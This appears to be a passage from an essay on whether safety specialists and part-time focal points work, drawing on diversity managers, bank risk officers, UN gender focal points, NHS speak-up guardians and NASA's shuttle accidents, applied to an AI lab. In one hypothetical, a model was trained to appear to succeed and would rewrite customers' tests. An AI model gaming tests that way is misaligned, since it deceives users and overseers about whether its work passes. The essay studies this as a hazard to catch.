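All of these studies also draw on one survey by one group of researchers. They use it to examine different questions, with samples ranging from 708 to 816 workplaces, but they aren't independent confirmations of each other. If personnel managers misremembered when their companies had appointed somebody, the error would affect all of the studies. Kalev and colleagues addressed this concern by rerunning their analysis using only the years from 1990 onwards, and found similar results.

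### Appointments made for show

Companies sometimes appoint a specialist to reassure outsiders. Sociologists have long suspected that employers appoint diversity officers for this reason. In their account, an employer under pressure from regulators or campaigners creates the post to look fair but keeps promoting the same kinds of people.

Dobbin and Kalev (2017), in *Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?*, argue that executives did not deliberately choose ineffective diversity programmes, since hardly anybody knew which programmes worked. Even sincere supporters of equality guessed wrong. Women in senior management encouraged their companies to adopt diversity training, which does little, but did not help to spread mentoring, which does more. Lawyers who negotiated settlements for victims of discrimination also asked for programmes that research has found ineffective. Diversity managers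 and task forces, which scholars had dismissed as symbolic, had real effects.

The argument is persuasive about the choice of programme, but there is an easier way to make an appointment harmless. Even an executive who has read no research can give a new officer no staff, time or access to decisions. The survey recorded only that a post existed, so its averages mix officers who had these things with officers who did not. The results do show that an employer's motive is a poor guide to the outcome. Someone appointed mainly to please a regulator may end up asking awkward questions, and a company may spend heavily and sincerely on training that changes nothing.

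### When everyone else relaxes

Dobbin also helped produce some of the best-known evidence against appointing specialists. Around the turn of the century, regulators introduced policies to control banks' risk-taking, and many banks appointed a chief risk officer, a senior executive in charge of managing risk. Banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a loan or a currency) then rose sharply. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, argue that the risk officers encouraged this growth. They studied the 157 largest banks in the United States, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

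Part of their explanation is that risk officers arrived aiming to maximise risk-adjusted returns, or profit per unit of risk, rather than to keep risk low. Suppose a bank can double its risk and triple its expected profit. Its risk-adjusted return rises by half, but its possible losses double. A risk officer who judges success by risk-adjusted return will recommend the deal. A University of Toronto account of the research adds that risk managers had played up their ability to increase profits, and so came to see derivatives as the right tools.

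The rest of Pernell and colleagues' explanation concerns everybody else at the bank and draws on research into moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. Appointing a risk expert is one such responsible act. In Pernell's view, managers in other departments also took the new post as a sign that somebody was already taking care of risk, so they had less reason to police themselves. Darley and Latané's students behaved similarly when they thought others could hear the seizure, although at the bank the other person had an official title.

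If the trouble came from what the risk officers were aiming for, a bank could avoid it by hiring officers who wanted less risk, or by rewarding them differently. If it came from others becoming less careful, even an excellent risk officer would have caused some of it. The growth in derivatives doesn't show which explanation is right, because one would expect it in either case. One would also expect it if banks that already planned to trade more derivatives appointed risk officers to manage them.

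Chief risk officers' jobs also varied. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some risk departments that wanted an expert voice in important business decisions and others that wanted to build risk into the way the bank measured performance. The officers also differed in whom they reported to, so a comparison of banks with and without a chief risk officer averages over very different positions.

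The danger of relaxation is easy to underestimate, because an organisation can gain hours of safety work and still notice less. Take the lab whose forty engineers, at 5 per cent each, had an 87 per cent chance between them of spotting a given fault in a given week. The lab now hires four specialists, each with a 15 per cent chance, and the engineers leave more of the looking to them, so that an engineer's chance drops to 2 per cent. The combined chance is:

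1 − (0.98⁴⁰ × 0.85⁴) ≈ 77 per cent

The lab is ten percentage points worse off after hiring four experts. If the engineers had cut their safety hours in the same proportion, from 160 a week to 64, the specialists' 160 hours would still bring the total to 224, and a manager looking at the hours would see a 40 per cent improvement. In this example the lab benefits only if each engineer's chance of catching a fault stays above about 3.4 per cent, which means it falls by less than a third. The numbers are invented, and specialists who each caught 40 per cent of faults would more than offset the loss. But the calculation shows why the behaviour of line staff after an appointment can matter as much as the quality of the people appointed.

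### A reason to doubt complaints

Appointing somebody, or announcing a policy, may also change how colleagues respond when a person reports a problem. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) tested whether signs of a commitment to diversity make people less willing to believe that a company has discriminated. The participants in its six experiments were white people and men, two groups that tend to do well at work. Some learned that a company had a "diversity structure", such as a policy, a training programme or an award, and others did not. In some experiments, participants described structures from their own workplaces.

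Participants thought that a company with such a structure treated women and minorities more fairly, even when there was clear evidence that it had disadvantaged them. The participants became less sensitive to discrimination and reacted more harshly to people who claimed to have suffered it. The result held for several types of discrimination, including unequal pay and biased promotions.

These experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys do. The researchers decided who heard about the diversity structure, so differences between companies can't explain the result. But participants were judging a situation described to them, not handling a colleague's complaint as managers, and the structures were policies, training and awards rather than appointed staff. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what an announcement does than of what happens when a specialist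 attends meetings and asks questions.

Follow-up studies extended the finding. In *It's fair for us*, Brady, Kaiser and colleagues ran three experiments with women, who might have been expected to be more suspicious. Even when a company's hiring decisions had disadvantaged women, participants considered it fairer to women if it offered diversity training, and were less supportive of legal action over sexism. In *Insidious procedures*, Kirby, Kaiser and Major (2015) compared a company that had won a diversity award with one that had won an award for something else. This is a useful check, since any award might make a company look good. They concluded that diversity awards make unfair practices seem legitimate.

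The same problem may also occur outside the laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination* reports that people who sue an employer for discrimination meet more scepticism, and are less likely to win, if the employer has a diversity programme. But employers with such programmes might also discriminate less, which would make some of those claims weaker.

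The follow-up experiments come largely from the team that ran the original ones, so they are not independent replications. The team's later work also suggests that people may react in ways other than feeling reassured. In *Diversity Initiatives and White Americans' Perceptions of Racial Victimhood* (2021), Kaiser, Dover and colleagues studied white people who saw diversity initiatives as harmful to their own group, and found little that reduced this perception. It persisted even when the evidence showed that white people had a clear advantage in the organisation. Engineers might likewise see a safety specialist as someone there to slow them down. That could make them less helpful to her, but it would hardly make them think that safety was already taken care of.

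At a lab, the reassuring effect would make it harder for the engineer with the nine runs to get others to listen. Colleagues who know that the company has a safety team and a published framework may assume that a serious fault would already have been found, and that she is exaggerating. *Mixed signals* (Dover, Kaiser and Major, 2019) advises organisations to build accountability into their diversity initiatives from the start. For a lab, that could mean requiring someone to answer her report in writing, whatever colleagues think of it.

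### Why some appointments help and others harm

Diversity managers and chief risk officers were both specialists in charge of a cross-cutting concern, but diversity managers seem to have made line managers more careful, while chief risk officers seem to have made them less careful. The interviews suggest one reason is that a good diversity manager made extra work for her colleagues, who had to justify their choices, whereas a risk officer's colleagues had less work if they came to believe that he was handling risk for them. A lab can check which effect a specialist is having by asking whether engineers spend more or less time on odd results after the specialist joins the team.

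A diversity manager's success was also easy to distinguish from the company's commercial success, because higher sales could not make up for a failure to increase the number of women in management. Risk officers, by contrast, had taken on an aim that combined safety with profit, so they could approve a dangerous product and still consider that good work. An AI company that tells its safety staff to help ship the best possible product quickly and safely risks giving them a similar aim.

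The history of federal inspections shows how much depends on what the people in a post do. The agency that enforces affirmative action among government contractors reviewed companies throughout the period Dobbin and Kalev (2007) studied. In the 1970s, its inspectors looked closely at how a company hired and promoted people, and asked for specific changes that had worked elsewhere. Under President Reagan in the 1980s, the agency did more reviews with fewer staff, and the reviews became quicker and less intrusive.

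At companies first reviewed in the 1970s, the odds of being in management rose by about 34 per cent for white women, 18 per cent for black women and 28 per cent for black men, on top of the general effect of each review. After a first review in the 1980s, only white women clearly gained, by about 8 per cent, and after one in the 1990s no group did. The effect of lawsuits did not decline in the same way, so it is unlikely that all legal pressure simply worked better in the 1970s. Companies that the agency reviewed early may still have differed from the rest. Counting reviews in the 1980s would have given the impression that supervision was getting stricter, although a first review had less effect than in the 1970s.

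None of these comparisons is a clean test of specialists against a general duty. When a company hires a diversity manager, it usually adds 40 hours a week of paid work on diversity. Some or all of the benefit might come from the extra hours, whoever works them. A fair test would give two sets of similar teams the same number of protected hours, with specialists working them in one set and line staff in the other. The comparison between task forces and full-time staff comes closest, since it sets line managers against experts, and the line managers did about as well. But nobody randomly assigned companies to either arrangement or counted the hours.

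The outcomes studied also differ from those that concern a lab. A company can count its women managers every year, and a specialist can show the figure to an executive who has made no progress, but a lab can't count the faults it failed to find in its models. Bank risk is a closer match, because a dangerous position can look profitable for years. That is a reason to give the bank study more weight than its single sample would otherwise deserve, and to be careful about expecting a head of safety to produce the steady gains that diversity managers did.

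## What happens when a focal point has the title but not the time?

The American surveys did not record how much time diversity staff had, so the United Nations offers better evidence. By the 1990s, its agencies already had gender focal points, who promote equality between women and men in an office's programmes and sometimes in its hiring. Since 2012, the agencies have had a common standard for how senior a focal point should be and how much time the role should take.

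### Who held the post

In 1998, a committee of UN agencies decided to study what the agencies' gender focal points did. The UN's population fund ran the survey, which 179 focal points and 109 supervisors answered. More than 90 per cent of the focal points were women, and most were junior, with titles such as assistant programme officer. Half had the role because their office had nominated them, whatever their skills or interests. Only a fifth had been hired into an established post, and a quarter had no official designation.

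A third of the gender focal points had no written description of their role. Only 7 per cent said their employers expected them to work on gender full time, although about a quarter did so in practice. Most also covered other subjects, sometimes as many as five, such as refugees, HIV/AIDS or the environment. Someone who split a 40-hour week equally among six subjects would have less than seven hours for each.

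Many focal points also had little influence. Almost a fifth took no part in decisions on gender issues, and how involved the others were depended largely on their job title and the size of their office. Most supervisors recognised that the workload was very heavy, but many also thought the focal points lacked expertise. Both supervisors and focal points said it was essential to have staff dedicated to the work, even if only a few.

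### A standard with a number in it

In 2012, the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed an action plan with 15 indicators of how well a UN body builds gender equality into its work. Each agency or department rates itself every year. One indicator deals with most of the survey's complaints. According to UN Women's *Gender Architecture Mapping & Costing Study* (2022), a body meets this standard if its focal points hold at least grade P-4 (a grade for experienced professionals, two steps below director), have written terms of reference and spend at least 20 per cent of their time on the role. It also needs a central gender unit with enough money and staff.

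The guidance in UN Women's *UN SWAP 3.0* loosens this requirement. Only one focal point in each body has to be at P-4, and the rest can come from any professional grade. Several people can also combine their hours to reach the 20 per cent. The average network in the 2022 study had 61 focal points. Read literally, the rule would allow a body with a network that size to comply if each person spent eight minutes a week on the role.

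The standard also does not create protected time. The guidance calls it "advisable" for supervisors to formally support the time allocation and suggests recording the allocation in performance appraisals, but it requires neither. Such a promise means little if nobody can make the employer keep it, a problem that also arose with OpenAI's pledge of computing power to a safety team.

The current version of the plan is stricter in other ways. A body whose focal points satisfy every condition now gets only the rating "approaches requirements". To meet the requirements in full, it must also set staffing standards and fund its gender unit according to an agreed formula.

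### How many bodies complied

The plan originally gave most UN bodies until 2017 to meet all 15 indicators. Two inspectors from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates the organisation's work, reviewed that first phase in *Review of the United Nations System-wide Action Plan on Gender Equality* (Kamioka and Cronin, 2019). The 2012 and 2017 figures below come from that review, the 2022 figure from the mapping study, and the 2018 and 2024 figures from UN Women's *From Reporting to Impact* (2025).

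| Year | Bodies that rated themselves as meeting the standard | What the indicator covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 12% | Focal points, gender unit and equal numbers of women and men on the staff |
| 2017 | 21% | The same |
| 2018 | 32 of 66 (48%) | Focal points and gender unit only |
| 2022 | 45 (63%) | The same |
| 2024 | 57 of 75 (76%) | The same |

By the 2017 deadline, only about one body in five met the standard. The share more than doubled a year later, but the indicator had changed. Under the old version, a body with excellent focal points failed if it had too few women on its staff. The new version assessed focal points and the representation of women separately, so the real trend is the rise from 48 to 76 per cent after 2018.

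Bodies were much quicker to make changes that needed little money. Between 2012 and 2017, the share that met the indicator on gender in internal audits rose from 13 to 88 per cent. Kamioka and Cronin found the least progress on staffing and funding. Even in 2024, only 16 of the 75 bodies had a funded network of focal points.

A body can also meet the standard and still be short of resources. In a statement to ECOSOC, UN Women (2025) said that 21 of the 75 bodies named limited resources as a barrier. Since 57 of the 75 met the standard, at least three of those 21 must be among them.

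### Did meeting the standard improve anything?

The plan did change how some bodies organised themselves. The UN's telecommunication agency appointed a senior gender officer, and the UN's drugs and crime office set up a dedicated team. Several departments gave their gender staff access to top managers, and many bodies revived inactive networks of focal points. Almost all the bodies told Kamioka and Cronin that the plan had helped.

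For the mapping study, UN Women collected answers from 49 bodies in 2020 and 2021. It found that most focal points spent an average of 25 per cent of their time on gender, which is above the minimum. But they often took on the role voluntarily, on top of their existing work. If their other work isn't reduced, 25 per cent of a 40-hour week adds ten hours, which are the easiest hours to give up.

In most of these bodies, only some focal points had written terms of reference. A third of respondents said that gender staff took part in key decisions only occasionally or not at all. Of the 49 bodies, 13 could produce an organisation chart showing where their gender staff sat. The situation across the UN may be worse, because bodies that met the standard were more likely to answer the survey.

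None of this shows whether the standard led to better results for women. Kamioka and Cronin wrote that it had "yet to be ascertained" whether a body that met every indicator would achieve more for gender equality. The plan's first phase measured policies and procedures, so even a perfect score would not have shown this.

The ratings were checked only lightly. UN Women had the equivalent of 2.5 staff to coordinate the whole plan and about three weeks each year to review the ratings. Even if those staff had done nothing else during those weeks, they would have had less than 20 minutes for each rating from the 66 bodies. The bodies could also ignore UN Women's comments. Fewer than half of the focal points who coordinated the ratings thought their own body's checks were very effective.

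Later versions of the plan added indicators for results. The number of bodies reporting "transformative results" rose from 9 in 2018 to 25 in 2024, and the number meeting the focal-point standard also rose. But these totals don't show whether the same bodies improved on both, so the standard has so far been linked only to compliance. At the start, UN Women had promised to keep each body's ratings confidential, partly so that nobody would be tempted to inflate them. With the individual ratings, a researcher could compare each body before and after it met the standard, as Kalev and colleagues did with American workplaces.

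### Hospital staff with the same complaint

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a different kind of focal point, the Freedom to Speak Up guardian. Guardians take concerns from staff who feel unable to raise them elsewhere, make sure managers respond, and tell whoever raised the concern what happened. They are also supposed to work on the reasons staff stay silent. At the lab, the engineer might go to a guardian if her manager told her to forget the nine odd runs. The guardian would press for someone else to examine the runs.

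The number of cases guardians handled rose from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). The number of guardians in NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, roughly doubled from 200 in 2017 to 417 in March 2026. Another 1,100 or so work in hospices, private providers and other organisations, so a typical trust guardian's caseload may have risen less steeply than the totals suggest.

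*Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025), the National Guardian's Office's summary of its annual survey, reported that many guardians lacked enough ring-fenced (protected) time to talk to workers and manage their cases. "Many" is vague, but the office's telephone log also suggests that guardians are short of time. Of the 184 support calls it took in the year to March 2026, 37 per cent came from guardians who wanted help with the role itself, often because they had too little time or weak support from leaders.

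The 2020 guardian survey had already led to a recommendation that leaders provide ring-fenced time, according to a briefing by NHS Providers, which represents trusts. Five years later, guardians were still asking for it. Some trusts did respond. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) noted that more of them were appointing full-time guardians, but it also found that confidence in organisations to deal with concerns was falling.

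More hours for guardians would not by themselves restore staff's confidence that concerns will lead to action, because a guardian with time to chase a manager every day can still fail to get an answer. In the 2025 NHS staff survey, 71 per cent of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55 per cent trusted their organisation to act on them.

In July 2025, a review recommended closing the national office that had repeatedly made this complaint, according to a board paper from NHSBT (2025), the health service's blood and transplant authority. The office's final report gave June 2026 as its closing date. NHS England was to take over some of its functions, and local organisations others. The standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires the guardian role.

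Under the new arrangements, the health care regulator is supposed to assess whether guardians have adequate resources. This could help, because a regulator that inspects hospitals has more leverage than an office that can only make recommendations. But guardians lose the people who trained them and took their calls. *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) describes a wellbeing survey in which guardians often called the role "lonely" and "vulnerable". The survey led to a call for guardians to receive supervision from outside their own organisations.

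### Less than ten minutes each

A focal point who spends 20 per cent of a 40-hour week on the role has eight hours for it. Divided equally among 50 colleagues, that is 9.6 minutes a week for each.

Most colleagues won't need anything from a lab's safety focal point in most weeks, so she can spend her time where it is useful. The table gives rough guesses at how long some of her tasks would take.

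| Task | Time needed | Does it fit in an eight-hour week? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone about a fault that another team has found | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Direct a colleague with an odd result to the right specialist | 10 minutes | Yes, several times |
| Ask five teams which odd results they closed, and why | 1 hour 40 minutes | Yes |
| Attend a launch planning meeting | 1 hour | Yes |
| Talk to each colleague for half an hour | 25 hours | No; it takes just over three weeks |
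| Investigate the nine odd runs | 24 hours | No; it takes three weeks |

A focal point with one day a week can ask questions and pass on problems, but can't investigate much herself. That may still be very useful, as it was for the diversity managers Dobbin and Kalev interviewed. But when an answer is unconvincing, she needs someone with more time, such as a central safety team, to take over.

A hospital trust in Wolverhampton divides the work of its speaking-up service between guardians and 16 champions, who are volunteers or nominees among more than 17,000 staff. The champions make the service known and help colleagues reach a guardian, who handles the concern. The trust says that doctors, who had rarely used the service, now speak up more often. This is the trust's own account, but it shows that a small amount of time can be enough for a role like the champions'.

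Even simple questions can overwhelm a focal point if enough people ask them. Suppose each of the 50 colleagues asks her one question a month, and each question takes half an hour. That takes nearly six hours a week, which she can manage. If they come to trust her and ask once a fortnight, she needs 12.5 hours a week but has only eight. Her backlog then grows by 4.5 hours a week, and after eight weeks it equals more than a month of her safety time. Colleagues who wait that long for an answer will probably stop asking, and others might mistake the drop in questions for a sign that all is well.

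Employers can also add subjects without adding hours. In 2022, 22 of the 45 UN gender units that met the standard had also taken on other subjects, such as disability or race, mostly without a matching increase in resources. If a lab asked its focal point to cover security and privacy as well as safety, and she split her day equally among the three, each colleague would get about three minutes a week on each subject.

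Software companies have a similar role called the security champion, a developer who handles a team's first security questions while continuing to write code. European law requires employers to give data protection officers the resources they need, but a champion's time usually depends on a manager's goodwill. Champions have the advantage of normally serving one small team. With eight colleagues instead of 50, the same eight hours a week provide an hour for each person.

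However, a smaller team doesn't shorten a long investigation. A lab could let a focal point spend three days in a row on urgent safety work and make up the time in her ordinary job later. She would still spend an average of 20 per cent of her time on safety, but her manager would have to agree to lose her even in the week before a launch.

Some UN agencies tie their staffing to the size of the job instead of relying on a percentage alone. UNICEF, the children's agency, says a country office with a budget above 20 million dollars should have a full-time gender specialist. A smaller office can have a focal point or share a full-time specialist with its neighbours. Only a quarter of the bodies in the mapping study had any staffing benchmarks.

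### Which failures have the best evidence?

The best-documented failure is giving the role to junior staff. The early UN survey found this, and UN Women says later reviews have often cited it as a sign that an organisation isn't committed to the subject. UN Women also says in its guidance that the focal point has often been the most junior woman in the office. The UN General Assembly repeatedly asked for more senior appointments. A junior engineer in the same position at a lab would have to ask people several grades above her to explain an odd result.

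Appointing someone senior solves that problem but may make the shortage of time worse, since senior people tend to be busier. The UN rule is meant to ensure both seniority and time, but bodies may pool the hours, so a senior focal point can hold the title while junior staff do most of the work.

There is also good evidence that organisations lose track of the role when people leave. In the mapping study, focal points changed so often that UN bodies could not say who held the role or how many focal points they had. The World Food Programme's headquarters found it impossible to stay in close contact with its large and fast-changing network. One UN employee reported being the "acting" focal point in a personnel department since a supervisor retired, on top of normal work, although the job description did not mention the role.

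Turnover is less damaging if somebody keeps a register and trains newcomers. In the year to March 2026, the National Guardian's Office removed 304 guardians from its list, equal to about a fifth of the 1,519 who remained, because they had left the role or had not kept up their training. But the office knew who had gone, and 456 new guardians completed its basic training, which includes a conversation with an experienced mentor. A lab with a few dozen focal points could do the same with a spreadsheet and a handover meeting.

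The evidence that focal points end up mainly filling in forms is more mixed. Kamioka and Cronin found that most UN bodies had tried to appoint a dedicated person to coordinate the action plan and its reports, and they warned against letting the exercise become merely bureaucratic. But most of the people they surveyed thought the reporting was manageable, and the 15 per cent who found it too heavy were mainly in smaller bodies with less expertise.

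Reporting also sometimes gave focal points more influence. UN Women sent the head of each body an annual letter about its ratings, which gave gender staff a reason to meet senior managers. But reporting is the greatest burden for people with the fewest hours. If it takes 100 hours a year, it uses about 5 per cent of a full-time specialist's time but more than a quarter of the time of someone who has one day a week for the role.

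Dropping safety work as a deadline approaches seems the most likely way for focal points to fail at an AI lab, but it is also the failure with the weakest direct evidence. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts it, and the UN's habit of adding the role to a full-time job makes it plausible. One respondent to the mapping study said that colleagues in finance and personnel, busy covering for people on holiday, were not willing or able to take on "extra activities", in this case answering the survey. But these surveys asked about typical working time, and a focal point who averages 25 per cent could still spend several weeks at zero. A lab could check by having its focal points record their safety hours every week and comparing the weeks before a launch with the rest of the year.

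## What happens when a focal point can warn but not stop the work?

Suppose the lab frees its focal point for three days to investigate the nine odd runs. By Tuesday afternoon she knows that training rewarded the model for appearing to succeed, so it will probably rewrite customers' tests too. The launch is still set for Wednesday. She had enough time to investigate, but she cannot stop the release, so she has to persuade somebody who can.

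### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's directors may be entitled to reject any plan the chief executive brings them, but they often approve it because he knows far more about the business. He then has real authority over a decision that is formally theirs.

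Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose among several projects without knowing at first which are good. At the lab, the boss could be an executive who can move the launch date, and the subordinate could be the launch manager. Their options might be a full launch, a limited release and a delay. With probability E, the executive learns what the options are worth, and with probability e, the manager does. If the executive learns this, she picks the best option for the company. If only the manager does, he proposes the option he likes best, and she accepts it because she expects to do better by trusting him than by guessing.

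Let B be the value of the best option to the company, and α the fraction of B that the company can expect from the manager's favourite. The closer α is to 1, the more the two of them want the same thing. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, the executive can expect:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose the executive is busy, so E is 0.2, while the manager knows the product well, so e is 0.9. If α is 0.7, the company gets about 0.70B. The executive makes an informed choice in 20 per cent of cases and accepts the manager's proposal in 72 per cent, although she always has the right to overrule him.

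This model can represent a safety focal point as someone who raises E. If her briefings raise it to 0.6, the company gets about 0.85B, and the executive accepts the manager's proposal unexamined in only 36 per cent of cases, so the focal point changes many outcomes without deciding anything. But part of the gain may disappear, because a manager who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into gathering information. If e falls to 0.6, the company gets about 0.77B and keeps less than half of the improvement.

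A focal point without a veto can be useful, but only if her warning reaches the executive in time and the executive believes it. Giving her the veto would not remove the need for information, because if she heard about a fault too late, or not at all, she would approve the launch just as the executive would.

Urgency makes this more likely. In another version of the model, the boss can start investigating only when she receives a proposal, and each day she investigates delays sales. The sooner the product will become obsolete, the sooner she should stop investigating and approve it. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose proposal suits him better than the company might gain by submitting it late, although the boss may find the delay suspicious. A launch manager who sends the safety file on Tuesday evening may have been busy or may want to avoid questions.

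People may also share less with someone who can overrule them. Suppose the launch manager has an early hint that would make the executive's investigation easier. If the executive learns the full facts, she will choose her favourite option, which gives the manager on average a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his own favourite. If she learns nothing, he gets his favourite whenever he is informed, with probability e. Sharing the hint therefore benefits him only if β is greater than e, so he would withhold it if β were 0.7 and e were 0.9.

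If the manager had the right to decide, he would lose nothing by sharing the hint, since the executive could only advise him. This is an argument for focal points without a veto, because teams may tell an adviser things they would hide from someone who could stop their work. But it is not a strong argument, because Aghion and Tirole doubt that the result would hold in more realistic versions of the model, and because a subordinate may share more with a boss who has the final say if their interests are close enough.

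### Safety staff whom nobody invited

NASA, the American space agency, has lost two space shuttles. After each accident, investigators looked closely at its safety staff.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had discussed problems with the joints for years. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, they warned the night before the launch that cold weather could freeze the rings and cause a disaster. Managers at the company and the centre rejected a delay, and the engineers had no power to stop the launch themselves. Investigators later concluded that these managers had also failed to tell senior shuttle officials, who could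 have stopped it, about the hazard.

NASA had a central safety organisation that might have passed the warning upwards. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard many hours of testimony before realising that no witness had mentioned it. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call on the night before the launch, and there was none on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

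NASA's safety organisation had too little staff time and too little independence. The chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a headquarters staff of 20. One of them spent 25 per cent of the working week on the shuttle's safety, reliability and quality, and another spent 10 per cent, about a third of a full-time post in total. The first would still have met the UN's 20 per cent minimum for a gender focal point. At the launch site, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle. At the centre in charge of the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw booster development.

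The safety staff also failed to use information they already had. Engineers found damage to the rings in the main booster joints only once in the shuttle's first nine flights, but they found it on more than half the missions from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last. The centre's head of reliability and quality told the commission that his staff had the data and that it "jumps off the page" when properly assembled, but nobody had assembled it. The commission partly blamed staff cuts, but a veto would not have helped because the office had not noticed the trend.

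Other information never reached the people with formal authority. In 1983, NASA reduced the range of problems that its centres had to report to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. The director of safety at another NASA centre had submitted the change, and later said it was meant to streamline the system. None of the monthly problem reports that the booster centre issued in 1984 and 1985 went to the programme's managers. After serious damage on one flight, the centre placed a formal constraint on the next six launches without telling anybody higher up. The constraint meant that the centre considered the problem serious enough to justify not flying.

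The agency's most senior shuttle official, Jesse Moore, did hear about some of the damage, but what he heard was misleading. Managers told him they were dealing with it by testing the joints at a higher pressure. They did not tell him that the new test was already in use, or that it could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. The commission thought nobody had deceived him on purpose. He had the authority to stop a launch, but he had to decide without the information the people below him had left out.

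NASA once had a panel on crew safety that brought together engineers, managers and astronauts. It met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but stopped functioning around 1980. After its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another group that took on neither its members nor its work. The commission wrote that the shuttle programme had "no focal point for flight safety" from then on.

The commission believed that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. That judgement is reasonable, but the commissioners already knew which of the shuttle's many hazards had turned out to be fatal. Safety staff in 1985 would have had to pick out the joints among those hazards and then convince managers who wanted to fly more often.

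### Safety staff who stayed silent

The commission recommended a new safety office, independent of NASA's programmes, whose head would report to the agency's top official and have direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The agency set up an office in July 1986. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), published after the second accident, the head of that office had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and the safety staff at NASA's centres still depended on other programmes for money.

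Several reviewers told NASA about this weakness. In 1990, Congress's auditors found that safety offices at the centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. They recommended central funding, which NASA did not introduce. An independent team reported in 1999 that the safety organisation was still not independent enough. In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve each flight. NASA and its main contractor would have held the other two, so the safety body could have stopped any launch by withholding its approval.

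The following January, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. It damaged the wing, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Engineers worried about the foam throughout the mission. A team assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. Other engineers described their concerns in e-mails that never reached the mission's management team. The assessment team's briefing took 40 minutes at one meeting, but managers at the next level up spent three minutes on the subject.

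Unlike in 1986, safety staff were included this time, but their presence made little difference to the decisions. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they sat on the assessment team and the management team and worked in the room where engineers evaluated the mission, but were "largely silent" in all three.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the safety staff's silence on a lack of skills and resources independent of the shuttle programme. The programme decided how much safety and engineering oversight it needed, and careers in safety had lost prestige. A safety engineer who objected would have been challenging the organisation that funded her job. This explanation is plausible, but the board could not compare these staff with similar colleagues who had independent funding. The safety staff may also have had few objections to raise, because they did not notice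 that the computer model engineers used to estimate the damage had been designed for objects about 400 times smaller than the foam.

People at NASA sometimes disregarded calls for a safety pause, and engineers who wanted to simulate a landing with a damaged tyre did so after hours. Yet in early briefings, officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. A lab that gives every member of staff the power to stop work would be making a similar promise, but at NASA the right to object was of little use to employees who expected their colleagues to resent them for using it.

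### Who has to prove what

Managers wanted proof that the foam had endangered the shuttle before they would act, but the engineers on the assessment team couldn't find out whether it had without the pictures they had been refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, and that operators of dangerous technology should have to show that it is safe.

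The focal point at the lab would have had the same difficulty if she had spoken up before finishing her investigation. Suppose she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the nine runs revealed a serious fault. If p is that chance, F the cost of releasing a faulty model and D the cost of a three-day delay, waiting is worthwhile if:

pF > D

If p is 0.1, the lab should wait if a faulty release would cost more than ten times as much as the delay. A manager who asks for proof will in effect delay the release only when p is close to 1, and by then there is little left to investigate. The calculation assumes that three days are enough to settle the question and that the lab can then fix the fault. Columbia's managers doubted that anything could be done for a damaged shuttle, but they had not studied the question.

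This doesn't justify stopping for every odd result. If the chance of a serious fault were one in a thousand, stopping would be justified only if the fault would do more than a thousand times as much harm as the delay. A focal point who repeatedly stopped work over such unlikely faults would exhaust her colleagues' patience, and they would probably tell her less afterwards.

### Taking the decision away from the project

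The board recommended an independent technical authority because it did not think more training or better procedures would be enough. The authority's engineers would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only they could grant waivers, or permission to fly without meeting a standard. They would also run the hazard reporting system, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

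Waivers show why the board cared who made these decisions. By 2003, the shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36 per cent of the waivers, at least 1,160, had not been reviewed in the previous ten years. The programme that wanted to launch had also been deciding which exceptions to allow. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

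In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the proposal would have given the same people formal authority and the information to use it. The proposed authority would have received hazard reports directly, and its engineers would have known the standards in detail because they had written them. A safety office that only approved launches would still have relied on the programme to tell it what had gone wrong. The board separately recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own funding and direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff.

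The Columbia Accident Investigation Board based its proposal on three organisations that it thought managed similar dangers well. Two were US Navy programmes: Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the reactors on nuclear-powered ships, and SUBSAFE, which the Navy set up in 1963 after losing the submarine Thresher. The third was the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that checks Air Force space launches.

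| Organisation | What the independent body does | What protects it from deadlines and budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Sets the limits within which the fleet runs its reactors | Programme managers control neither its technical decisions nor its funding; the director serves at least eight years |
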